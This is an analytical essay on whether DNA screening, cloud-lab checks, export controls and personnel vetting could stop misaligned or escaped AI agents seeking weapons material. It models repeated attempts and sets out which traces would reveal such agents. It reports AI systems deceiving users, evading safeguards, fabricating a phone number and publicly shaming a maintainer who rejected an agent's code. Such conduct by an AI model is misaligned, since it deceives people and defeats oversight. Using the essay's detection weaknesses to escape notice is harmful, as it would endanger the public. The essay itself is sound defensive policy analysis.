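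Nucleic acid screening in the United States has been voluntary for most of its history. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. An executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding, but another order in 2025 reversed this and left the rules uncertain. Many companies wanted firmer rules. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA provider that screens both sequences and customers asks for national standards and consequences for firms that ignore them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) covers a similar appeal from June, in which scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

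On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must send orders above a minimum length to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Until now, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, the system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect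 in October 2027.

It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. A machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. This provision may matter most for AI agents, because the check is in the equipment and applies even if an agent sends a job directly to the machine and no salesperson sees an order.

The policy applies only to recipients of federal research money. NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier, and two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would provide a basis for this. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers. NTI wants a law combining the two bills to include tests of screening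 software against AI-designed sequences. A proposal published by Harvard's Belfer Center would also require firms to report customers who fail a legitimacy check, so that the authorities would have a record of the refusal.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. The European Union's Biotech Act includes screening provisions, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and Britain has made mandatory screening a priority. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty because foreign firms want American customers. There is already some evidence of this. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers needed to use a supplier that screens to qualify for US grants.

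### Why screening does more than block orders

IFP argues that people underrate screening when they ask only whether it stops a particular sale, because it can also deter people from trying and help the police find those who do. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced the device, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it. In IFP's model of DNA screening, the benefit is small while few providers screen but rises quickly once more than 50–60% do. IFP's target is for 80% of providers to screen.

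Blocking an order works just as well when the principal is an AI, because the DNA still doesn't ship. Investigation still works in part, because a flagged order leads investigators to an account, a payment and a delivery address, and usually to a person. Deterrence is more doubtful because punishment is a weak threat to an escaped agent, but screening may still deter the person who would receive the parcel.

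In its coverage estimates, IFP assumes that a bad actor may give up. If the actor were harder to discourage, more of the benefit would have to come from blocking and investigation, and a target of 80% coverage might be too low.

### Orders through an intermediary

If a principal works through an intermediary, the supplier sees only the intermediary. Export officials have dealt with this for decades by asking about the end user as well as the buyer. Similarly, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, DNA guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, covers verifying that each recipient, including the end user, is legitimate. It also covers keeping records of transfers, so that the material can be followed after the first sale.

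A contract laboratory or manufacturer is a supplier and may also be an intermediary. Its staff can ask what the work is for and refuse it, and they can often judge it better than the firm that sold them the materials. These checks assume that a person or company behind the client will take responsibility for the work.

The intermediary might also act knowingly. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, mentions the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's worry that a superintelligent system could manipulate a rogue human into making and releasing a lethal virus. O'Hanlon supports screening people who seek to use advanced DNA synthesis tools, along with "societal verification" of top scientists, which generally means relying on colleagues and the public to notice and report violations. Both ideas suit Bengio's scenario fairly well. Even if the AI system has no colleagues, the scientist it manipulates does,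 and they may notice a change in behaviour that would not appear on an order form.

An AI principal working through people thus departs less from existing models than one might expect. The supplier still checks a real person, who can lose a job or be arrested. The check does not reveal whose goal the order serves, but this was often unclear with human networks too.

### Institutions and automated laboratories

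An embedded agent may not need to approach a supplier as a new customer, since its institution already has accounts, licences and equipment. Automated laboratories are the clearest example. In a cloud laboratory, customers design experiments through a website and robots carry them out. According to Brockmann and colleagues, the customer usually creates a profile with personal information, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment details, plans the experiment in the provider's software and sometimes sends in samples. The laboratory then returns data and occasionally physical products. Export controls can apply both to what the customer sends and to what the laboratory returns.

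Brockmann and colleagues think these laboratories do limited screening, and want governments to issue guidance and make providers more aware of the rules. They also stress that such a laboratory could help with only some steps of a weapons programme, mainly development and testing. Large-scale production would very likely attract attention.

Laboratories can check the experiment as well as the customer. In a news report reposted by Softnews, cloud laboratories say that they review all planned experiments and can reject those that look dangerous, and that their digital records make monitoring easier than in an ordinary laboratory. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, is less confident, because the companies say they work only with trusted partners but also want to open up their market. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026)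 proposes automating part of this review with software that would flag any plan to make new DNA and send it for biosecurity screening before the robots started.

AI systems already direct experiments of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments in a robotic cloud laboratory, according to Asia Times. People set the goal, the model proposed the experiments, and robots carried them out and returned the data for the next round. Known companies were responsible for the software, so a check on the customer would have examined those companies and rightly found nothing wrong.

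With an embedded agent, the buyer's identity is usually genuine. It is harder to establish whether the institution approved this particular action, and the institution is in the best position to find out. Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built an internal control of this kind for a chemistry laboratory. Their agent chose measurements and interpreted the results within limits that people had set for the whole series of experiments. Any operation that changed the equipment's state needed authorisation and validation, and left a record. The agent flagged failed experiments, and its ranking of a set of chemicals matched one from conventional software. Human chemists confirmed its readings.

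This suggests that an agent can still be useful under tight limits. It is weak evidence about a misaligned agent, because nothing suggests that this one was trying to exceed its limits. The Federation of American Scientists recommends similar measures for high-risk uses such as biological design, including stricter approval as the risk rises, independent review and audit logs. Somebody also has to read the logs in time, and nobody did when the agent in the CRUX test invented a phone number.

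### Stocks held by states

A state's own stocks of weapons and weapons materials can't be ordered from a supplier, so the main controls on them are physical protection and personnel vetting. Barriers, alarms and guards detect intruders and delay them until help arrives, and regular stock counts show whether anything is missing. The armed forces or the facility's operator runs these measures, and a government regulator usually oversees the operator.

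Vetting examines the people who are given access to dangerous materials. In the United States, the FBI checks anyone who seeks access to the pathogens and toxins on the government's list of "select agents". The American armed forces run a reliability programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, and supervisors and medical staff keep assessing them after they start the job. These checks are designed for human beings, who have records, health and behaviour that other people can examine.

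An AI system has none of these, but it also can't physically enter a site. Physical protection and vetting therefore still target the right person, the one who can reach the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency's idea of an unwitting insider also fits an employee whom an AI system has misled. A state can also decide whether any AI system has a role in managing its stocks, a choice that a commercial supplier may lack.

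### Checks on items and checks on buyers

The table puts the controls that examine items first, followed by those that examine uses, buyers and people.

| Control | Who runs it | What it examines | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control lists | Governments and exporters | The item | Nothing about the buyer |
| DNA sequence screening | Synthesis firms and specialist screeners | The item | Nothing about the buyer |
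| Authorisation built into benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturers and verified screeners | The item | Nothing about who sent the job |
| Review of planned experiments | Remote laboratories | The experiment | Nothing about the customer |
| Physical protection and stock counts | Facility operators and armed forces | The material and anyone who approaches it | Someone or something has to reach the material physically |
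| Catch-all export controls | Governments and exporters | The suspected use | Somebody has information about the buyer's purpose |
| End-user statements | Governments and exporters | The buyer and the stated use | The signer knows the purpose and can be held to the statement |
| DNA customer screening | Synthesis firms | The buyer and the reason for the order | The buyer has a real identity and a record that others can check |
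| Customer checks at remote laboratories | Laboratory providers | The buyer | The named customer controls the account |
| Authorisation and audit logs for AI agents | The institution that deployed the agent | The agent's action | The institution supervises its agent |
| Personnel vetting | Employers and security agencies | The person on site | The person is human and has a history |

A dangerous sequence is equally dangerous whether a student, a terrorist or an AI agent orders it, so a check on the item would flag an AI principal's order as reliably as anyone else's. But many item checks only identify orders that need review. Researchers have good reasons to order some sequences of concern, for example to develop a vaccine, so a firm that finds a match still has to decide whether this customer should have it. Export licensing is similar. Officials review the sale of a listed item, and their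 decision often depends on the end user. In these cases, whether an AI principal gets the item depends on a check of the customer's identity.

Item checks also have limits. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against lists will probably miss future AI-generated sequences that do not match known agents and toxins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a possible partial remedy from Google DeepMind, whose SynthID Bio project showed that developers could watermark AI-generated protein designs without making the proteins work less well. A supplier could learn from a watermark that an AI tool had produced the design, but not who had placed the order, and many honest scientists use such tools.

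Some specialists want more emphasis on checking customers, partly because it is hard to predict what a new biological design will do. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters on biological AI tools are badly suited to preventing misuse. It proposes three tiers of checks on the tools' customers, borrowing from the rules against money laundering.

This seems sensible for human misuse, but it weakens protection against misaligned AI because it relies less on checks that work regardless of who is ordering and more on checks that depend on the customer. That is a reason to keep improving both kinds of check, and to be wary of any plan that verifies customers instead of examining their orders.

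### Who answers for an AI agent's order

Ordinary businesses face a milder version of the identity problem, since their customers increasingly send AI agents to shop for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that existing customer identification rules cover the human but not the agent. A business may not know whether the customer authorised the agent, how far the agent's authority goes, or whether it is still the agent the customer set up. The paper recommends that organisations deal only with registered agents, which would also give customers a verifiable record of what the agents did in their name.

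*How to Count AIs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from company law. Someone who doubts that a firm is genuine can phone it, meet a manager or ask for a notarised signature, but none of these checks works for an AI agent. The paper proposes legal entities called "A-corps", through which agents would do business. An agent would present a credential signed with a secret digital key, and the other party would check it against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already verify websites in a similar way.

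*Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties each agent to a verified user. In its example, an agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The buyer's agent first confirms that its operator is its verified user, and then the agents verify each other. Payment stays within limits the user has approved, and an audit trail records the transaction in case of a dispute.

All three proposals cover general commerce. No rule on sensitive materials yet appears to require an accountable human behind an AI agent's order. The new American DNA policy requires suppliers to verify their customers, but the published summaries do not mention agents. A Hyperdimensional essay suggests a similar requirement, that only agents tied to a responsible human should operate heavy equipment, but the suggestion has no legal force.

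Such a requirement would help most with embedded agents. If a named person at the institution had to confirm each order for a listed item, an agent that exceeded its instructions would have to get its order past someone with a reason to question it. The requirement would be less useful if that person approved hundreds of orders a day without reading them. A registry would let suppliers turn away an escaped agent that no one was accountable for, but they would still need their ordinary checks on customers who claim to be human.

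## The chance of success when the actor can copy itself

Every control on materials stops some attempts and misses others. To work out an overall chance of success, analysts often use an event tree, a method that engineers apply to failures in large systems such as nuclear reactors. They split an attempt into steps, estimate the chance of passing each one, and multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₂ is the chance that an actor passes the second step if it has already passed the first, and so on.

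### Two estimates of nuclear terrorism

The political scientist John Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, listed twenty barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. As an illustration, he assumed the group had an even chance of overcoming each one, which he thought was far too generous. Its chance of overcoming all twenty would then be one in 1,048,576. If its chance at each barrier were one in three, the overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

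Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, had reached a much higher figure. Bunn, a Harvard researcher, started with the number of attempts:

Chance of an attack in a year = 1 − (1 − P)^A

A is the expected number of serious attempts a year, and P is the chance that a given attempt ends in an attack. His example has two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, so A is 0.6. He sorted attempts into four types and gave each a chance of success. On average, an attempt has a 20% chance of acquiring a weapon or the material for one, and a group that gets that far has a 28% chance of carrying out an attack. P is therefore 5.6%, and the chance of an attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over a decade.

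Bunn called these values one plausible set, said that nobody could calculate the risk reliably, and invited readers to try their own values. Halving both the chance of acquisition and the chance of making a working weapon lowers the ten-year probability to 8%. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) found his calculation plausible but would have put the probability at about a tenth of his.

Much of the gap between Mueller's and Bunn's estimates arises because Mueller multiplies the chances of clearing twenty barriers, while Bunn's P multiplies the chances of success at only three broad stages. A group would need about an 87% chance at each of Mueller's barriers to match Bunn's 5.6%. Bunn also counts only groups capable enough to have some chance of success.

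The assumption that barriers are independent matters at least as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all groups are competent and have a 90% chance at every barrier, while the other half are incompetent and have a 10% chance. The average at each barrier is still 50%, but a randomly chosen group now has about a 6% chance of passing all twenty, because the competent groups tend to pass one barrier after another. Mueller knew that his barriers were not fully independent and argued that even a thousandfold correction would leave the odds tiny. In this example the correction would have to be more than sixty thousandfold. The example is extreme, but it gives reason for caution about AI agents, since one general improvement in ability could help at many steps at once.

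No terrorist group has carried out a nuclear attack in the twenty years since Bunn's paper, but this does not settle the dispute. If his yearly figure had stayed constant, there would still have been an even chance of no attack. Downes and Hobbs (2017) report in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that the data are too thin to support any meaningful probability, and they think such calculations are more useful for showing where experts disagree.

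### Repeated attempts

Bunn's two groups make about one attempt every other year. An AI agent that could copy itself might make many more. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With invented values of p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 63%, so a defence that stops 999 attempts in a thousand would probably fail at least once.

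Repeated attempts help much less when each one is almost certain to fail. Mueller calculated that if an attempt has a 50% chance of passing each of his twenty barriers, a thousand attempts would have less than one chance in a thousand of producing a success. Reaching a 50% chance of at least one success would take roughly 727,000 attempts.

The attempts may also all fail for the same reason. Suppose they face one shared barrier, which is open with probability 0.1 and otherwise blocks every attempt. If it is open, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. A single attempt still has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts will succeed is now only about 10%. The table compares the two cases, using the same invented numbers.

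| Number of attempts | All independent | One shared barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

However many attempts the agent makes, its chance of success cannot exceed the chance that the shared barrier is open. Defenders therefore gain more from strengthening that barrier than from strengthening the later ones. Halving the chance that it is open cuts the total chance of success over a thousand attempts from 10% to 5%, while halving each attempt's chance of success beyond it barely changes the total. Similarly, when Bunn assumed better security for nuclear materials at their source, which would affect most kinds of attempt, the ten-year risk in his model fell from 29% to 14%. But a check is only a shared barrier if nearly everyone applies it, which is an argument for making screening rules universal.

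Copies of one AI system probably share many weaknesses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that shared failures limit what 67 leading models can achieve in combination. If a system answers each question by choosing one model's answer, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of one model should have even more in common than these different models do. They wouldn't fail identically, though, because a model that fails a task may pass it on the next try.

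Copies that communicate are harder to predict. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction among language models can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse their preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the size of the group. Testing one copy may therefore be a poor way to predict how a thousand would behave together.

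Copies can also share what they learn from a failure, but defenders can do the same. Mueller points out that each foiled attempt is likely to expose a flaw that the authorities then fix. Suppose that attempts happen one after another and that the whole campaign ends once the authorities are alerted. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting them (again, invented numbers), the chance that a success comes before an alert is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, even with unlimited copies. Alerts offer less protection if many attempts happen at once, before anybody can respond.

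### Whether copying multiplies physical attempts

A thousand copies of an escaped agent could draw up a thousand plans, but copying software does not produce more technicians, premises or materials. If a physical attempt cost $1 million, a figure invented for illustration, a hundred copies that each made a dollar an hour in profit could pay for less than one attempt a year. That is fairly close to the rate Bunn assumed for two terrorist groups.

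Copying could help most with the digital part of an attempt, such as planning, earning money and looking for people to hire. Suppose an attempt has a digital part that a single copy completes with probability a, and a physical part that succeeds with probability b and that the agent can afford to try only once. With n copies working on the digital part:

Chance of success = [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] × b

If a is 0.02 and b is 0.05, both invented values, one copy has a 0.1% chance of success and a thousand copies have a 5% chance. Adding more copies would raise the chance very little, because they all face the same physical barrier. So when an agent can copy itself, controls on materials and on the people who handle them provide more of the remaining protection.

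An agent embedded in institutions could be an exception. If a hundred institutions deploy the same system, each supplies its own staff, premises and accounts, so a flaw in the system could lead to a hundred physical attempts without separate funding for each. The number of attempts would depend on how many institutions bought the system, not on how often it copied itself. But the developer could withdraw every copy once one institution noticed the problem.

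### Adversaries who adapt

Risk analysts criticised this kind of arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors. He also argued that analysts should study how an intelligent opponent pursues its goals as it learns more, instead of directly guessing the probability of its actions.

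The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the formula for natural hazards but called it "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Terrorists may change their target when a defence improves, whereas strengthening the buildings in one city does not make an earthquake more likely in another. Downes and Hobbs report that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many people.

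*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an apparently reasonable estimate leads to the wrong defence. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked and nobody had prepared for it. The defender can prepare fully for one plan, cutting the deaths it would cause to 100,000, or partly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Because B is more likely to work, the standard analysis recommends preparing only for B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A whenever it won't. Preparing only for B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing partly for both saves 576,000.

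They also consider an attacker who waits until the odds are good enough. Such an attacker makes fewer attempts and succeeds more often, so the chance of success depends partly on patience. An AI agent could be very patient if it could keep running while it waited.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the method by arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a machine. Ezell added that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for what only the attacker knows. Their reply seems right, and it applies to an AI agent that notices a gap in its supervision before its supervisors do.

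In 2008, the National Research Council reviewed the US government's model of bioterrorism risk and concluded that an adversary's choices should be an output of the analysis, not an input. It also rejected the model's treatment of repeated attacks, because every value in the model would change after the first attack. The formula for repeated attempts has the same weakness, since it keeps p fixed. It works best when attempts are so close together that neither side has time to learn.

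Cox's alternative is to work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. This assumes an attacker who calculates well, which may describe a capable AI agent better than it described Aum Shinrikyo. It also requires some idea of what the attacker wants, and nobody may know what a misaligned system wants. When reliable probabilities are unavailable, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss in the worst case consistent with what is known.

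### Estimates that go out of date

Bunn could reasonably hold his numbers fixed for ten years because terrorist groups tend to change slowly, but AI companies release more capable models every few months. If an actor's chance of success at each of twenty independent steps rises from 50% to 80%, its overall chance rises from about one in a million to 1.2%. At 95% per step, its overall chance is 36%.

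Not every step gets easier as a model improves. Suppose the chance of success rises from 50% to 95% for the ten of the twenty steps that depend on the model's ability, but stays at 50% for the ten that depend on physical controls. The overall chance rises about 600-fold but is still only about one in 1,700. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may increase threat, vulnerability and consequence together, so analysts should not assume that the other factors stay constant as models improve.

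A new generation may also get past a shared barrier that stopped the last one. If each generation had an independent 10% chance of getting past it, the chance that at least one of five would succeed would be 41%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, and they would probably rise over time if getting past the barrier depends on out-thinking people.

AI agents are easier to study than terrorists in one respect, because researchers can have a model repeat a step a thousand times and count the successes, which they can't do with a terrorist group. For many digital tasks, they can replace some guesses with measured rates and update them whenever a new model appears. The rates may still be too low if a model detects that it is being tested and holds back, and they don't cover the physical steps or how often a model would make an attempt.

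## How detectable such an agent would be

An attempt to acquire a weapon can also fail because somebody notices it in time. Human proliferators have usually been detected through their facilities, purchases, travel, communications or defectors. For example, neighbours complained about the smell from one of Aum Shinrikyo's buildings, and a shipment to Libya exposed part of the Khan network.

An AI agent would leave few of these traces itself, but the people and firms working for it would leave nearly all of them.

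| Trace | The AI agent itself | The people and firms it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Space in a data centre, like any other customer's | A workshop or laboratory with an address |
| Purchases | Computing power and online services | Materials and equipment |
| Travel | None | Site visits and deliveries |
| Communications | Messages to helpers, and perhaps between copies | Messages to the agent, to suppliers and to one another |
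| Defectors | None, unless one copy informs on another | Anyone who becomes suspicious |

The more helpers an agent needs, the more likely one of them is to expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper independently has a 10% chance of becoming suspicious enough to tell somebody. The chance that at least one will talk is then 19% with two helpers and 65% with ten. However, a helper who believes a cover story has less to report than a defector who knew the plan.

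An AI agent also leaves some traces that a human group does not:

- Computing use: a human conspirator can think for free, but an agent uses computing power whenever it works.
- Payments: unless an institution covers the bill, the agent has to pay for that computing power, and the seller keeps a record.
- Calls to model providers: many agents run on one machine but send each step of their reasoning to a model in a provider's data centre, and the provider can log the requests.
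- A traceable developer: somebody built and trained the underlying model, which gives investigators a place to start.

Some of these traces are faint. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens (fragments of words) a day, at a cost of about $75. An ordinary business could easily spend that much, so investigators could not identify a rogue agent from the bill alone.

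### Twelve traces in three layers

Bollinger and colleagues studied how far open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect an AI system outside human control. They used their 14 interviews and a literature review to list 12 traces such a system might leave, then rated each trace for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The table groups the traces by layer.

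| Layer | Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Conversations that users post, showing manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| Behaviour | Far more work or skill than the task requires | High | High |
| Behaviour | Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High |
| Behaviour | Strange chains of decisions, such as replaying patterns from training | Medium | Medium |
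| Behaviour | Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |
| Infrastructure | Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Infrastructure | Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high with regulators' access | High |
| Infrastructure | Activity and leaks in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Infrastructure | The security record of companies that sell agents | Medium | Medium |
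| Infrastructure | Habitual choices, such as particular cloud providers | Medium | Medium |
| Institution | Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Institution | Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |

These ratings are expert judgements that nobody has been able to check against a confirmed case, and the behavioural ratings draw on only three interviews.

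The three experts on behaviour agreed that an agent's output was the best guide to whether it was an AI. Human attackers tend to do the minimum, while an AI system might do far more than necessary, or use state-level skills on a trivial target. This sign is probably less useful for weapons, because we would expect a state-level effort from anyone who seriously wanted a weapon.

The interviewees disagreed about whether technical traces would reveal an agent. A cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The most capable models need large clusters of chips, which few companies operate, so an agent that relies on such a model has to go through one of them. But much legitimate traffic goes to the same companies. A software engineer thought it would be "futile" to try to tell agents from people by such traces,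 and recommended looking for suspicious activity whoever was behind it. That advice suits weapons controls, since a suspicious order deserves attention whether a person or an agent placed it.

Another interviewee, who had worked on detecting attacks, was pessimistic about software that flags anything unusual, saying "we never really succeeded at that." Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. But nobody has observed an escaped agent that seeks weapons, so there is no example to describe.

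Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources should be "complementary, not primary". Outsiders can use them to spot anomalies, follow trends and argue for access to private data. But the most revealing records belong to AI companies, cloud providers and the institutions that deploy agents, so outsiders relying on open sources cannot detect a loss of control as it happens, or with much confidence. One interviewee thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily.

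Of the 12 traces, purchasing records are the most relevant to weapons work, but Bollinger and colleagues include them mainly to notice when an institution's decisions are drifting. A proliferation analyst would have to add the physical traces that helpers leave, such as flagged orders and unexplained deliveries.

### Why an embedded agent is harder to see from outside

An escaped agent's dealings with outside companies often leave a record, but an embedded agent works on its institution's own systems, so outsiders see only the results. To show that the agent had exceeded its instructions, an investigator would have to compare what its managers wanted with what it recommended and what happened, and only the institution has all of that information.

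Outsiders may still notice later effects. Government purchasing records are often public and can go back decades, so Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for changes after an AI system arrives, such as contracts going to fewer and fewer suppliers. Such a change could have many innocent explanations, including a new minister or a competitor's bankruptcy.

An embedded agent becomes easier to detect if it acquires resources outside its institution, because it then leaves the same kinds of records as an escaped agent. But if the institution already has a laboratory and accounts with suppliers, the agent might have little reason to do so.

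Detection therefore depends largely on people inside the institution, who may not be looking closely. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports that officers using AI-assisted targeting systems approved some recommendations in as little as 20 seconds. One engineer they interviewed expected agents to act unchecked because people had become "lazy".

Once investigators suspected an embedded agent, they would know more about it than about an escaped one, including its assigned goals, its access and the pressures on the people who deployed it. One interviewee compared an escaped agent to an alien invasion, because analysts would have no history from which to guess its goals.

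Bollinger and colleagues recommend prioritizing embedded agents for now, since the necessary capabilities already exist. That seems right, but it means that the institutions that bought the agents have to do much of the monitoring, and they may be reluctant to discover that they made a mistake.

### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory, provides the largest collection of evidence from ordinary use. The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deceit or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. They then used AI models to narrow down the results.

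| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a quick first screening flagged | 183,420 |
| Posts with credible evidence on closer analysis | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The second model scored each flagged post from 0 to 9, and posts scoring at least 5 counted as credible. A score of 5 means that a mundane explanation is less plausible than a worrying one, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent offered code to a widely used software library. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Common Dreams reported that the researchers considered most of the deception "low-stakes".

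The collection is good evidence that AI systems outside the laboratory disregard instructions, get round safeguards and mislead users, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so, since it leaves out uneventful conversations. Some screenshots may be fake, and some users may have misunderstood what they saw. Other incidents are missing because nobody noticed them or posted about them.

The trend is also hard to interpret. The count rose nearly fivefold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, while flagged posts rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI does not explain the whole increase. Wider use of agents might explain much of it, because an agent that works for hours has more chances to misbehave than a chatbot that answers one question.

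Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June 2026, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) also describes a near doubling in July. Yet July's figure is 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the counting rules changed, the daily number fell between March and June, and the steep rise of the first five months did not continue. News of the Hugging Face break-in may also have encouraged people to report odd behaviour in July.

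The method would probably miss most agents seeking weapons. It relies on users posting their conversations, and an escaped agent working for itself has no user. A person it had hired might post its messages, but only if something seemed wrong. Employees of a defence ministry are unlikely to share their logistics system's answers on X. The Observatory is therefore more useful for learning what AI systems tend to do than for catching a particular proliferator.

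### Rare agents and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare. Suppose that one account in a million at a cloud company belongs to a rogue agent, and that a detector catches 99% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In a million accounts, it will probably flag the one rogue agent along with about 1,000 innocent customers, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct.

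The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(rogue | alarm) = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of accounts that are rogue (the base rate), d is the share of rogue accounts that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Raising d would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct, because the detector already catches nearly all rogue accounts. For half of the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

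A solution that takes fewer resources is to apply a different check to the accounts that the first one flagged. The table shows the results if all checks are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

| Checks an account has failed | Chance that it is rogue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Independence is hard to achieve. Two programs that analyze the same billing records will tend to flag the same innocent customers. A cloud company's records and a chemical supplier's records have much less in common, so a match between them would be stronger evidence. But the two companies may not know they share a customer, and privacy law may prevent them from comparing their records.

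Searching a smaller group also helps. If one in 10,000 customers ordering a sensitive item were acting for a rogue agent, about 9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Most would still be false, but investigators could work through them. Looking for agents at the point of supply is therefore more promising than searching all the world's computing accounts.

All of these base rates are invented, and the true number of rogue agents seeking weapons may be zero, in which case every alarm is false. The Observatory is a real example of how false alarms can outnumber real ones. Only about one in 205 of the posts that passed its first screening held up on closer analysis. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had deliberately told the first model to include doubtful cases, which is sensible when a second check takes little effort but much less so when each alarm leads to a police raid.

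### Working out who or what is responsible

After a genuine alarm, investigators still have to work out who or what was behind it. When the suspects are human, this mostly means identifying the culprit, but Bollinger and colleagues argue that with AI, investigators must first determine whether they are looking at a misaligned system, a system controlled by a human attacker, normal behaviour in unusual conditions, or a publicity stunt. One interviewee gave the example of a social network for AI agents on which many of the accounts appear to have had people behind them.

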